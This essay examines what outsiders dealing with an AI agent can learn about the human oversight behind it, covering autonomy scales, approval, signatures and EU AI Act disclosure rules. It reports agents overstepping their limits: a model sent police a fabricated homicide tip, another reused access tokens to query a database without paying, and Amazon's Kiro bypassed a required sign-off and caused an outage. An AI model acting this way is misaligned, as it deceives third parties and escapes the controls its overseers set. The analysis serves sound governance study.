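# Disclosing the human oversight behind an AI agent's actions

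## What the other side of a deal can know about an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as sending messages, placing orders, filling in forms or changing records, whereas an ordinary chatbot only answers questions. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. The counterparty is whoever or whatever the agent deals with on the principal's behalf, such as a shop, a landlord, a police department or another firm's software. The principal chose to use the agent, but the counterparty usually did not and often has no relationship with the company that built it.

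Businesses have adopted agents quickly. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) cites a McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies from the summer of 2025, in which 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents. As agents spread, more people deal with one without having asked to, which raises the practical question of what someone should tell them. A European Union duty that took effect in August 2026 covers the fact that a person is dealing with an AI system, but not the human oversight behind it. Human oversight is any arrangement by which a person can set limits on an agent, approve its actions, watch it, stop it or correct it. A counterparty may care a lot about these arrangements, because they affect whether a strange request reflects somebody's decision or a software error, and how long an error is likely to go uncorrected.

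Take a small furniture maker that receives an order from a purchasing agent: 40 chairs at €90 each, €3,600 in all. The maker builds to order, so if it buys the timber and the buyer then disowns the purchase, it has a workshop full of chairs that nobody asked for. Before starting, it might want to know five things:

1. whether it is dealing with an AI at all;
2. for whom the AI acts;
3. what the AI may do for that principal, for instance which goods it may buy and up to what sum;
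4. whether a person approved this order, in the sense of consenting to these 40 chairs before the order went out;
5. how closely anyone supervises the agent in general.

The maker could learn any of these without learning the others. For example, if a hotel sends an order from its own address under the manager's name, the maker knows who is buying but has no hint that software wrote the message. If the order comes from a marketplace account with the heading "automated purchasing assistant", the maker knows it is dealing with software but not who will pay.

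A supplier can also know an agent's limits without knowing whether a person approved the order, or the reverse. The hotel might tell its suppliers that the agent may buy furniture up to €5,000 an order. The maker can then see that €3,600 is within the limit, but the hotel may have set that limit so that nobody has to look at orders of this size. Or the maker may know, and even have proof, that the manager approved the 40 chairs, but not know whether the agent could order 400 more tomorrow. A payment company could confirm that the cardholder consented to €3,600 without revealing the cardholder's name.

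General supervision is also different from approval of a particular order. A bookkeeper who reviews the agent's purchases every Friday is supervising it, but when the agent orders chairs on Tuesday, no one at the hotel has seen the order yet. Another hotel might leave its agent alone for months but approve this one order because it was unusually large. The maker can use the Friday review to judge how long a mistake would go unnoticed, but approval of the order matters more when deciding whether to buy timber today.

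### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

In July 2026 the Philadelphia Police Department received a message from an agent and could establish none of the five facts. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, and the principal was Anthropic, which was running an automated test. The model's task was "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages", according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press story. One of those pages was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the department collects tips on open homicide cases. At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July the model filled in the tip form for a real killing and submitted it.

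Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reproduces the text of the tip from Anthropic's account. The tip began, "I may have information regarding this case." The supposed witness recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the website contained no description of a perpetrator. The tip asked the police to get in touch, but the model had left the name and contact fields empty.

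According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic's instructions barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, giving personal data, buying anything or making destructive submissions, but did not forbid it to send a form. Leaving fields empty was consistent with the ban on giving personal data, but those fields were the only place on the form where the police might have looked for a principal.

The tip therefore looked to the department like one from an anonymous member of the public. Nothing in it showed that the sender was software or connected it to Anthropic. The limits on the model existed only in its instructions, which the police had never seen. Nobody at Anthropic can have approved the tip, because the company did not know it existed, and the police had no way to find out that it was unapproved. The only supervision of the tip seems to have been logs that somebody would read later.

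Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days after it was submitted, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). According to press reports, the company notified the police on 7 October, 81 days after the submission. Anthropic says it shared the finding on 8 October. TechCrunch, which Bot Mutiny cites, reported a notice on the 7th and a meeting the next day, which would account for both dates.

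The police did not know about the tip until that notice, Fortune reported. They then searched the website's records, found the submission marked as spam and confirmed that it had never been forwarded. The department called the delay "unacceptable" and objected to an AI system presenting invented information "as though it came from a person with knowledge of a homicide".

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) lists the tip among several cases it describes as having "minimal real-world impact". Anthropic believes the model was only producing example content for its task and was not trying to mislead anyone. That may well be right, and it matters for judging the model, but the police would have received the same words either way. They were protected because the tip was marked as spam, and they learned what had happened because the sender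 reviewed its own logs and decided to report what it had found.

If the tip had carried a line identifying it as the product of an automated Anthropic test, anyone who opened it could have discarded it and called the company the next morning. But a model that has to write the label itself might leave it out, through the same poor judgement that led it to submit the form. This is a reason to prefer identification that the surrounding software attaches to every message, whatever the model writes.

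Anthropic disclosed another case in the same report, in which a model submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped before submission. An official who opened one of these forms would see a completed form like any other. Only the agent and its principal knew about the restriction that the model had overstepped.

Bystanders are also exposed to harm outside company tests. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses 695 incidents from two public repositories of AI failures, and some of the high-autonomy incidents harmed people who had never used the agent. In one case the paper describes, Amazon's agent Kiro was assigned to fix a bug. It inherited an engineer's elevated access, bypassed the two-person sign-off that Amazon required for changes to live systems, and took a cloud service offline in mainland China for roughly thirteen hours. If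 a customer of that service had asked about oversight beforehand, they could have been told correctly that Amazon required two people to sign off every such change, and still have wrongly believed that the change that caused the outage would get that sign-off.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the way a company or user sets up an agent, and not the underlying model alone, decides how much people can find out about a failure and whether they can halt or reverse it. Incident reports, they note, rarely document approval requirements or the scope of an agent's actions consistently enough for a finer comparison. The researchers fell back on sorting cases into low and high autonomy. So even after a failure has become public, outsiders often cannot reconstruct whether a person approved the action. (The repositories collect reported failures, which means that the 695 cases say nothing about how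 often agents go wrong.)

### What agents disclose by default

The AI Agent Index is the fullest survey of current practice. It covers 30 prominent, publicly available agents chosen from 95 candidates: 12 chat applications with tools, 5 agents that operate a web browser, and 13 platforms on which businesses build and run their own agents. Staufer and colleagues recorded 45 items of information about each as of 31 December 2025. They worked from public documents, websites, papers and demonstrations, and did not test how the agents behaved. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but received substantive comments on only 4 of the 30.

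For 21 of the 30 agents, they found no documentation that the agent tells users or third parties by default that it is an AI. They summarise this as most agents not disclosing their nature, which goes a little beyond the count. An agent may disclose that it is an AI even if its maker never documented this, and a documented default may fail in use. The figure better measures what a counterparty could look up, and by that measure the result is poor.

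The business platforms generally pass the obligation to their customers. If the hotel had built its purchasing agent on one of these platforms, the hotel would decide whether to tell the furniture maker that it is dealing with software.

Even fewer, 7 of the 30, published both a stable "user agent" string and the ranges of internet addresses their agents connect from. A user agent string is a short text that a browser or other program sends with each web request to identify itself. Any program can copy another's string, so the string alone is weak evidence of who is visiting. A website that also knows the published addresses can check whether a visitor using the string connects from one of them. Another 6 agents used strings like those of the Chrome browser and connected from residential or local addresses, so that their traffic resembled a human visitor's.

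Even the good practice helps the furniture maker only if the order comes through its own web shop and someone there inspects the traffic, so it does nothing for an order sent by e-mail. When it does help, the furniture maker learns which company's product is visiting the shop, but not which of that company's customers wants the chairs.

Some of this reticence is deliberate. Perplexity, whose Comet browser contains an agent, justifies ignoring robots.txt, the file where a website states which automated visitors may fetch which pages, by arguing that AI assistants "work just like a human assistant" when they fetch content for a user. On that view, the website is in effect dealing with the user. Amazon disagreed and threatened legal action because Comet did not identify itself as an agent. The analogy seems weakest on identification, since a shop can at least ask a human assistant whom they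 work for.

The Index's cutoff was seven months before the EU disclosure duty began, so its figures come from a period when disclosure in Europe was largely voluntary. Companies may have changed their defaults since.

The Index has no count of what agents tell counterparties about approval and supervision, but it does record how the products worked. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent required its user's approval for sensitive steps such as checkout. Comet proceeded on its own once a user had given it a task. HubSpot's Breeze, a platform for business agents, required approval by default, but agents that start on an automatic trigger could run in the background without it. On 6 of the 30 products, all of them business platforms, a deployed agent could respond to an event such as a new e-mail and carry out the task with no person involved.

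A furniture maker that knew an order for 40 chairs came through ChatGPT Agent could infer, with some confidence, that a person had agreed to the checkout. It would be relying on the product's documentation rather than on evidence about that particular order. It could not infer the same from the name of a platform like Breeze, because there the business user chooses the settings.

### Signatures and tokens

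ChatGPT Agent was also the only product in the Index that identified itself by digital signature. A digital signature is a value that a sender computes from a message with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed that exact message, so the check fails if someone changes the 40 chairs to 400 after signing. OpenAI's agent signs each web request this way, and the receiving website verifies the signature against a key that OpenAI has published.

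This is much stronger evidence than a user agent string, because an impostor cannot produce the signature without the secret key. It also solves the problem raised by the Philadelphia tip, since software can attach the signature automatically, whether or not the model mentions what it is. But a signed message is only as informative as its contents. The furniture maker would learn from a signed request that ChatGPT Agent sent the order. The maker would need a statement signed by someone in a position to make it to learn that the agent acts for the hotel or may spend up to €5,000.

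A token is a piece of data that a system issues and later accepts as evidence of permission. In payments, a token can also be a substitute for a card number, which the issuer can restrict to particular uses. Anyone who obtains a token can use it unless the issuer has tied it to one holder.

Anthropic's October report contains two examples, both involving a more capable model, Claude Mythos 5. In one, a local government's online property map had a settings file with valid access tokens in it. The model opened the file, took the tokens and queried the map's server itself. In the other, it obtained a token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried the agency's database "without paying the fee", as Bot Mutiny quotes the report. The tokens were genuine in both cases, but the agencies had not meant them for this use. If the furniture maker's web shop accepted an order because it came with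 a token for the hotel's account, it would know that the sender had the token but would still have to find out how the sender got it.

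## Autonomy, oversight and approval told apart

If a hotel calls its purchasing agent "autonomous", a supplier could take this to mean that the agent is good at buying things, or that nobody checks its orders. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) uses the word only in the second sense, defining autonomy as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to work without its user's involvement. On this definition, a highly capable agent that must consult its user before every step has less autonomy than an agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day with nobody watching.

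Other researchers use "autonomy" to mean a kind of skill. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) defines an agent's autonomy level as the most complex kind of task at which its success rate exceeds a chosen threshold. Knowing that level would help the hotel decide whether to trust the agent to order furniture. The furniture maker could use it to get some idea of how likely the order is to be sensible, but not to learn whether a person had seen it, so the design definition is more useful for disclosure.

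### Five roles for the user

Numbered scales of automation are an old idea. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely, and adopts the five levels of Feng and colleagues for its own risk ratings. Each of the five takes its name from the role left to the user. Applied to the hotel and its 40 chairs, they look like this:

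| Level | Role of the user | What the hotel manager does | What the furniture maker could infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans the purchase and directs it; the agent helps on request | The manager decided to place this order |
| 2 | Collaborator | Plans with the agent, shares out the work and can take over the agent's part at any time | The manager is working on the purchase, but the agent may have placed the order |
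| 3 | Consultant | Comments on the agent's plan and answers its questions; can pause it but may be unable to take over | The manager knows about the purchase, but may not have seen this order |
| 4 | Approver | Steps in only when the agent is stuck, needs a password or reaches an action that requires sign-off | A person approved the order if orders require sign-off, and probably not otherwise |
| 5 | Observer | Can read the activity log and shut the agent off | Nobody approved the order before it went out |

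A lower level of autonomy does not always make approval more likely. At level 2, the agent might order the chairs while the manager is choosing curtains. Level 4 is the second most autonomous, but a level 4 agent that must ask before every payment gives the maker better evidence of approval. The name "approver" for the level 4 user is easy to misread, because this user approves only the exceptions. Feng and colleagues let the user list in advance which actions need sign-off, but warn that an agent may not reliably recognise which actions are consequential. An order for €3,600 might be consequential for a small hotel but routine for a chain.

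Competing scales add to the confusion by using the same label for different things. In *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), an agent at level "A3" carries out tasks under human supervision, and people can interrupt it. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), an agent at "A3" executes consequential actions autonomously within set limits. A furniture maker who heard only that an agent runs at A3 could not tell whether anyone was supervising it.

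### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose that a third party certify how autonomous an agent may be. An autonomy certificate would be a digital document that states the highest level at which an agent can operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. The published version of *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* suggests that certificates could be issued by government agencies such as the UK AI Security Institute, non-profits such as the testing organisation METR, or commercial firms.

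The developer would give the issuer a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", meaning evidence and argument that the agent behaves at, say, level 3 and no higher. The issuer would run private tests, then either grant the certificate or ask for a revised agent or case. The developer would have to renew the certificate after adding a tool or moving the agent to a new environment, because either change can affect when the agent asks for help.

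Feng and colleagues suggest measuring an agent's level of autonomy with an "assisted evaluation", in which a human or AI user stands by and the level depends on how much help the agent needs to pass. Suppose the pass mark is 80% of a set of tasks. An agent that reaches it working alone counts as level 5. If it falls short, the user approves and rejects its actions, as at level 4. In the next round the user also gives advice, as at level 3, and so on until the agent passes.

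This seems to make the level depend on capability again. A clumsy agent that never consults anyone would fail when working alone, and the test would then provide help it cannot use. The agent might never receive a level, even though in real use it sends out orders that nobody has seen. The test also measures only the least help an agent needs to succeed on sample tasks, whereas the certificate is supposed to assure readers that the agent will involve its user at least that much everywhere else.

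The certificates are meant mainly for developers, auditors and other agents. Developers could use them to decide which parts of an agent to test hardest, or to predict which agents will work well together. For example, a team made up only of level 1 agents would do nothing until someone gave it instructions. The 2025 working paper proposes storing the certificate with the agent's identifiers or credentials, so a furniture maker with the right software might be able to read it too. But the maker would learn only the agent's maximum level of autonomy. If the certificate is for level 4, the manager may have approved the chairs, or nobody may have looked at them.

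### Before, during and after an action

The levels describe how much a user is involved. For the furniture maker, it often matters more when the user gets involved.

The manager can set limits before the agent starts, such as the hotel's ceiling of €5,000 an order. This is a standing authorisation, meaning consent given in advance to any action that meets stated conditions. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) develops a fuller version for agents that act too often for anyone to check each step. The principal writes down the purposes of the work, what the agent may and may not do, what it should weigh when no rule applies, and when it must return a decision to a person. She later inspects what the agent did and revises the instructions.

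Their example is a secretary agent that handles correspondence for the leader of a research group. Each meeting it declines is reasonable to decline, but over a week it mostly turns away students, whom she is committed to mentoring. A student who knew that she had written the agent's rules might conclude that she wanted to see less of her students, but she never chose that outcome and would reject it if she saw the pattern.

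Approval comes later, when the agent has a particular action ready and waits for a person's consent. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) compares this to a gate, because nothing happens until the person acts, and contrasts it with a switch, where the process runs by default and a person can redirect it. Suppose the agent writes to the manager, "I will order the 40 chairs at 5 p.m. unless you object." If the manager is on a plane and misses the message, the order goes out. The hotel could say that the manager had the last word, even though the manager did not approve the order.

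Someone may also watch the agent at work, with the power to stop it. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 products in their Index. They found none for 4 others, even though these agents carry out tasks on their own. Some business platforms offered only a way to stop every agent at once. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examines 22 agent systems and distinguishes interrupting an agent from taking over its work. It also describes a "watch mode", in which a product requires the user to supervise directly while the agent is on a sensitive site such as a bank's. The paper notes that a user whose only job is to watch may stop paying attention.

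Stopping an agent does not cancel an order it has already sent. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes whether a person must approve an action, which depends on the system's design, from whether anyone can undo it, which depends on the action itself. If a hotel's agent has placed an order and the maker has already cut the timber, stopping the agent helps neither the hotel nor the maker.

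Review afterwards is the weakest protection for the supplier who receives the first bad order, since it mostly improves later ones. Whether a review can prevent an order depends on whether the order has taken effect, not how many days have passed. If the agent holds Tuesday's orders until the bookkeeper reads them on Friday, she can prevent the chair order. If the agent has already sent them, her review can only change what it does next week. Baum and Laux therefore group review before release with live oversight, despite the delay.

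### The agent in general and this order in particular

"Our agent asks before it pays" describes how a system generally works, while "The manager approved these 40 chairs on Tuesday morning" describes one action. A supplier can infer the approval from the general practice only if the agent must ask and the software enforces that requirement. Amazon's sign-off rule, for example, did not stop its agent Kiro. If people can only veto or interrupt the agent, the supplier cannot tell from the general practice whether anyone approved a particular order.

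General statements also go out of date as people change their habits. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes autonomy as "not a fixed property of a model or system", because the model, the product and the user's habits all shape it. In Claude Code, the company's programming agent, users with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved every action about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so many had probably moved from approving each action to watching the agent work. The default setting at the time required approval of each action, so a counterparty who assumed that users kept the default would have been wrong about a large share of experienced users.

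The company that makes a model often cannot correct a false impression of how much human oversight an agent has. Anthropic notes that when other firms build agents on its models, an agent that appears to run alone may have human review later in the process that Anthropic cannot see. Users may also be mistaken, and a hotel manager could sincerely describe a check that does not exist. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) cites a study in which some participants misunderstood when they needed to take over from an agent.

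One agent can work at several levels of autonomy at the same time. Staufer and colleagues place ChatGPT Agent anywhere from level 2 to level 4, and found browser agents that ask their users only at high-risk steps such as logins and payments. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats autonomy as something an organisation chooses for each class of task. In the chair order, the hotel's agent might compare sixty suppliers overnight with nobody watching, then ask the manager before paying the €3,600. When nobody is there to receive the chairs, the maker complains, and the agent replies on its own that the hotel will pay €150 for a second delivery.

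If the hotel had described this agent as "level 4, user as approver", the maker might assume the manager had agreed to the €150. If it had said "level 5", because the agent does most of its work alone, the maker might doubt an order that the manager had approved. An average of the two levels would misstate the manager's role in both decisions.

### Cases that strain the definitions

Suppose the manager approved a plan to buy 40 dining chairs for at most €4,000, and the agent chose the maker, the model and the price. The manager never approved this specific order, so the plan is a standing authorisation. If the plan had named the maker, the model and the €90 price per chair, and the agent had followed it exactly, approving the plan would have amounted to approving the order.

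Plan approval may still be valuable, because people seem to give plans more thought than single actions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents and 3% of its requests for permission to take a single action. Some of that gap must come from the requests themselves, since most are probably for safe, routine commands. Still, a supplier might prefer an order that follows a plan the manager has argued over to an order the manager approved with little thought.

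The same article describes an agent whose actions another AI system approves. Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several subscription plans have started in "auto mode", in which an automated classifier checks each action and either allows or blocks it. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program goes back to asking the user. The classifier may therefore have approved some actions in a session and the user others. In October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on those plans.

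The level scheme does not settle how to describe this, because Feng and colleagues allow an agent's "user" to be another AI, so the approver at level 4 may not be a person. According to *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), human oversight in the usual sense requires supervision by at least one natural person. A person who turns on the classifier, or accepts it as the default, has set a limit beforehand. The hotel should then tell the maker that an automated check passed the order, even if that check is more reliable than the manager.

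The hotel's purchasing agent might hire a freight agent as a sub-agent to arrange transport, which makes the purchasing agent the freight agent's user. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* gives this power its own level, A4, at which an agent may both act and delegate limited authority to others. If the freight agent asks the maker for special packing at €200 and says its user has approved the cost, that is true, but the user is software. The manager's approval of the chairs covers the packing only if it included transport costs.

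The last case is a manager who can intervene but never does. If the order cannot go out without the manager's sign-off, each sign-off is an approval, though a routine click may be worth little. If no sign-off is necessary, Baum and Laux argue that a manager who watches and does nothing has not contributed causally to the order. They add that watching still has value because the manager would have stopped a defective order. That holds only if the manager is really watching, which the maker cannot tell from the order. It would look the same if the hotel's manager had not opened the dashboard since March. IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, advises organisations to audit their human oversight regularly. For an outsider, the date someone last checked the agent's work is more informative than knowing that someone could check it.

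### A short description for an outsider

Suppose the agent sent the chair order on its own, within its €5,000 limit. The hotel could describe the oversight accurately in three statements:

- No person approved this order. The agent sent it under a rule that allows furniture orders of up to €5,000.
- Our bookkeeper reads the agent's orders every Friday, most recently on 5 June, and can cancel any that the supplier has not started.
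- This applies to orders only. The agent also answers messages about deliveries, and nobody reviews those answers.

If the manager had approved the order, the first statement would include that approval and its terms, 40 chairs at €90. If software had approved it, the first statement would identify software as the approver. Any live monitoring belongs in the second statement, together with what the person watching can still stop.

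This disclosure would be hard to shorten, because the maker needs all three statements. It learns from the first whether anyone at the hotel has agreed to buy these chairs, and from the second how soon someone would notice a mistake. The third keeps it from relying on the agent's €150 offer as if it were the manager's. An autonomy level would add nothing the maker could use. With the three statements, it could ring the hotel now, or wait until after Friday's review to buy the timber.

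## What EU law makes an agent disclose

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of the European Union's AI Act has required the provider of an AI system to design it so that people who interact with it directly find out that it is an AI, unless this is obvious or the law authorises the system for fighting crime. The provider is the body that develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. Article 50(1) places no duty on the deployer, which uses the system under its own authority. If a software company sells the hotel its purchasing agent, the software company must make sure the furniture maker learns that software is placing the order.

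This differs from what Staufer and colleagues found in their Index, where business platforms mostly left disclosure to their customers. A hotel that builds its own agent and runs it under its own name is also a provider, while one that uses a finished agent unmodified is only a deployer. Many businesses fall in between because they assemble an agent from a platform's parts, and they could probably argue for either classification.

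The EU AI Act never uses the word "agent". *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) says this was deliberate, because lawmakers wanted to regulate systems by what they do, not by how engineers build them. In April 2026, the paper reported that the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents. That changed on 20 July, when the Commission published guidelines on Article 50, C(2026) 5054. Official copies are on the Commission's page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026).

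The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Article means. Lawyers at Bird & Bird, writing about the May draft for Conventus Law (2026), expect national authorities to follow the guidelines closely anyway.

### The maker and the manager

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) address agents in paragraph 31, which covers any agent that can interact with people while carrying out its tasks. The paragraph's examples are bookings, correspondence, contract negotiations and purchases.

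Providers must design such agents to disclose "both their artificial nature and the person on whose behalf they are acting". The Commission wants this so that people can see where an action comes from, who delegated the authority for it and who is accountable for the consequences. The second disclosure is for outsiders like the furniture maker, since the hotel manager already knows whom the agent works for.

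Agents should identify themselves as AI to the people instructing them, here the manager, at every new interaction and at key steps, such as when they ask for authorisation, report back or seek validation. This applies even when they rely on the output of other AI systems. The Commission does not give a reason for this disclosure, but one purpose may be to keep the manager from mistaking an agent's request for a colleague's.

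"Disclosure at the point of authorisation" means that the agent must make clear to the manager that it is an AI when it asks her to sign off the 40 chairs, but nobody has to tell the maker whether she did.

Some summaries lose the distinction between what an agent must disclose to the person instructing it and what it must disclose to third parties. William Fry's *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026) reports that agents must disclose their nature and their principal, but omits the duty towards the people instructing them. Greenberg Traurig's *Deepfakes, Chatbots, AI-Generated Text* says it makes no difference whether the agent is talking to the person who instructed it or to a third party. That fits the May draft, which contained a single duty for everyone, but not the final text. Lexgo's *AI & Transparency series*, written by two Stibbe lawyers, describes disclosure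 to the person directing the agent separately, but does not mention the duty to name the principal.

Providers often cannot predict whom an agent will meet, so they should build and instruct it to identify itself wherever contact with a person is reasonably likely. This includes people who represent a company, such as the furniture maker's sales clerk, even though the customer relationship is between two businesses. Requiring disclosure to be part of the agent's architecture also helps with the problem in the Philadelphia tip, where a model left to write its own message might have left out the label. But for these unpredictable encounters, the wording is only that the agent should "disclose itself as such", without repeating the duty to name the principal.

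### Does the Article really require the principal's name?

The text of Article 50(1) requires that people be "informed that they are interacting with an AI system", but does not mention whom the system acts for. Paragraph 35 of the Commission's guidelines describes the substance of the notice and mentions only the "artificial, non-human nature" of the other side. The Commission's question-and-answer page, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, also does not mention the principal, and neither does *Interactive AI systems that interact directly with individuals* (2026), an explanation for providers by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

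The duty was a late addition. The European Commission's *Draft guidelines for stakeholder consultation* (2026), published in May, required agents to disclose only that they were AI. Bird & Bird thought that even this draft went further than the Act, because it extended the disclosure requirement from cases where contact with a person is certain to cases where it is plausible. The Stibbe lawyers make a similar point about the final version, which covers agents merely "capable" of interacting with people, while the Act covers systems "intended" to do so.

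The best argument for the Commission's position rests on the purpose of the transparency rules, which is to reduce impersonation, deception and fraud. An agent that discloses that it is software without naming its principal can still deceive. If the furniture maker receives an order from "an AI purchasing agent", it knows to be careful but not whom to call. When an agent acts in someone else's name, a notice without that name arguably leaves out part of what the person is interacting with.

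This is probably not enough. A law's purpose can guide the reading of unclear words, but these words are fairly clear, and lawmakers could have asked for the principal's name if they wanted it. The Article therefore does not seem to require naming the principal. A provider that hides that its agent is an AI plainly breaks the law, but one that discloses the AI and omits the principal would have a respectable defence in court. A cautious provider will still include the name until a court rules.

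The guidelines also leave practical questions open. The software company does not know who will use its agent, so it can only provide a field for the name and rely on the hotel to fill it in. It is also unclear how specific the name must be. A private person who sends an agent to buy a sofa may not want every shop it contacts to have her name, and the Commission does not say whether "a private customer" would be enough. The Consumer Rights Directive already fills part of the gap for consumers buying from an agent, because it requires traders to identify themselves before a distance contract. It does not help a furniture maker selling to an agent.

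### What the maker still does not learn

A message that complies with the guidelines could begin, "This order comes from an AI agent acting for the Hotel Miramar." That gives the maker the first two of the five facts it wanted. Neither the Article nor the guidelines require disclosure of the other three. The provider does not have to state an autonomy level, the €5,000 limit, whether anyone approved the order, or how often the bookkeeper reviews the agent's purchases.

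The Commission's guidelines are much more detailed about the form of the notice. One prominent notice before the first interaction is usually enough, with reminders in riskier settings, including those where people need to stay aware of an agent's actions and in control of them. A line in the terms and conditions is not enough on its own, and neither is a machine-readable mark that people cannot see, the word "assistant", or a statement that a system "uses LLMs". The agent must also disclose that it is an AI when someone asks what they are dealing with, but the guidelines do not require it to answer if the maker asks whether the manager has seen the order.

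In a footnote, the Commission says EU digital identity wallets could hold proof of an agent's identity and authorisations, but it presents this as a useful technique, not something the maker can demand.

The provider can skip the notice if a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person would find it obvious that they are dealing with an AI. The Commission limits this exception to cases where "almost no doubt" remains. A coding assistant available only to professional developers qualifies, but an agent's e-mail ordering chairs would not, since a person could easily have written it. The provider can also skip the notice for a system authorised by law to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crimes, but a police chatbot that takes crime reports from the public still needs the notice.

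It is less certain whether the Article would cover something like the Philadelphia tip. The guidelines define interaction as the capability for a two-way exchange of a "genuine conversational or responsive character". The model submitted a form and left the contact fields empty, so the police had no way to reply. But the system was capable of conversation, and a one-time exchange can be enough, even if no person starts it. Calling the exercise a test would probably not have exempted it, because the Act's exclusion for pre-market testing does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

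### When both sides use agents

Suppose the furniture maker also has an agent, which receives orders and puts them in the production schedule. The guidelines exclude "backend machine-to-machine calls" between AI systems, including agents, if the outputs are not intended to reach a person. The hotel's agent could then order 40 chairs from the maker's agent, and neither would have to disclose anything to a person.

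The exclusion does not apply when the chain of agents reaches a person. Paragraph 31 includes agents that work through other agents which deal with people directly, and the Stibbe lawyers conclude that the duty still applies if the exchange between machines is just one link in such a chain. If the maker's agent writes to the workshop owner, "The Hotel Miramar wants 40 chairs by June, shall I accept?", the hotel's agent should have been designed with the owner in mind.

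But the guidelines do not say how agents should pass the information on. The maker's agent has to identify itself as an AI when it asks the owner for authorisation, even if it relies on what another AI sent. It does not clearly have to add that the hotel's side was also software. The owner could therefore know that her own agent is an AI and still assume that a person at the hotel chose the chairs.

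If the order goes straight into the schedule, the owner may not learn of it until the timber arrives. Article 50(1) requires the least disclosure in this case, where people on both sides are paying the least attention. A firm that wants to know more has to ask for it by contract or build its own agent to ask.

### Review that removes the label

In two situations, the involvement of a person removes a duty to disclose AI.

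Article 50(1) applies only to direct interaction, so it does not cover a customer service worker who uses an AI tool to help her write to a customer. Under paragraph 30 of the Commission's guidelines, the provider of a service that mixes human and AI messages must ensure disclosure for the AI-generated ones, unless people have "properly reviewed and sent" them and are the main interlocutors. The "mere possibility" of human review does not excuse leaving out the notice. Both of these clauses are new since the May draft.

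The hotel could handle the chair order in several ways:

| What happens at the hotel | Must the order disclose AI? |
|---|---|
| The agent drafts the order; the manager checks it and sends it herself | No |
| The agent drafts the order; the manager pastes it into an e-mail unread | Probably, since nobody properly reviewed it |
| The manager approves the order; the agent sends it | Yes, on the wording, since no person sent it |
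| The manager could have stopped the order but did not look; the agent sends it | Yes |

The maker would receive the same notice, "an AI agent acting for the Hotel Miramar", with each of the last two orders, even though a manager spent an hour on one and was asleep for the other. The hotel may add that a person approved the order, but no rule requires it to.

The other situation arises when a deployer publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on a matter of public interest. Article 50(4) requires the deployer to label that text, so a town whose agent posts storm warnings would have to label them. The label is unnecessary if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

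The Commission explains what counts as review in paragraphs 133 to 138. One or more people with relevant knowledge and professional judgement must deliberately examine the substance of the text and at least check the facts. Editorial control means that a responsible editor has actual authority to approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds. Spell-checks, automated review, the mere existence of an editorial policy and "cursory editorial approval" do not count. The exception is lost if an AI makes a substantive change after the sign-off. Whoever holds editorial responsibility should also publish their identity and contact details somewhere easy to find.

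This demanding test does not formally apply to the chair order, because a private order is not a publication. But paragraph 30 does not define "properly reviewed", and an authority could reasonably borrow from the test for published text to interpret it. The manager would then have to check the number of chairs, the price and the delivery date against what the hotel needs. If the agent changed 40 chairs to 44 after her review, it would no longer cover the order. The Stibbe lawyers derive a similar standard from data protection law. They say the person must genuinely assess the AI's suggestion, and that copying and pasting it is not enough.

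Together, these exceptions mean that if everybody followed the rules, the maker could take the lack of a notice on an e-mail order as a sign that a person had written the order, or had at least reviewed and sent it. But nobody has to state that the review took place, and the maker cannot inspect it.

How safely a maker can take a missing notice to mean that a person wrote or properly reviewed an order depends on how many providers comply. Suppose that of 1,000 orders, people write or properly review 700, and agents send the other 300 unreviewed. If 90% of those 300 carry a notice, 30 do not, so 30 of the 730 orders without a notice, or about 4%, are unreviewed. If only half carry one, 150 of the 850 orders without a notice, or about 18%, are unreviewed. Published text is somewhat better in this respect, because the reader can at least look up who took responsibility for it.

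### Decisions about people

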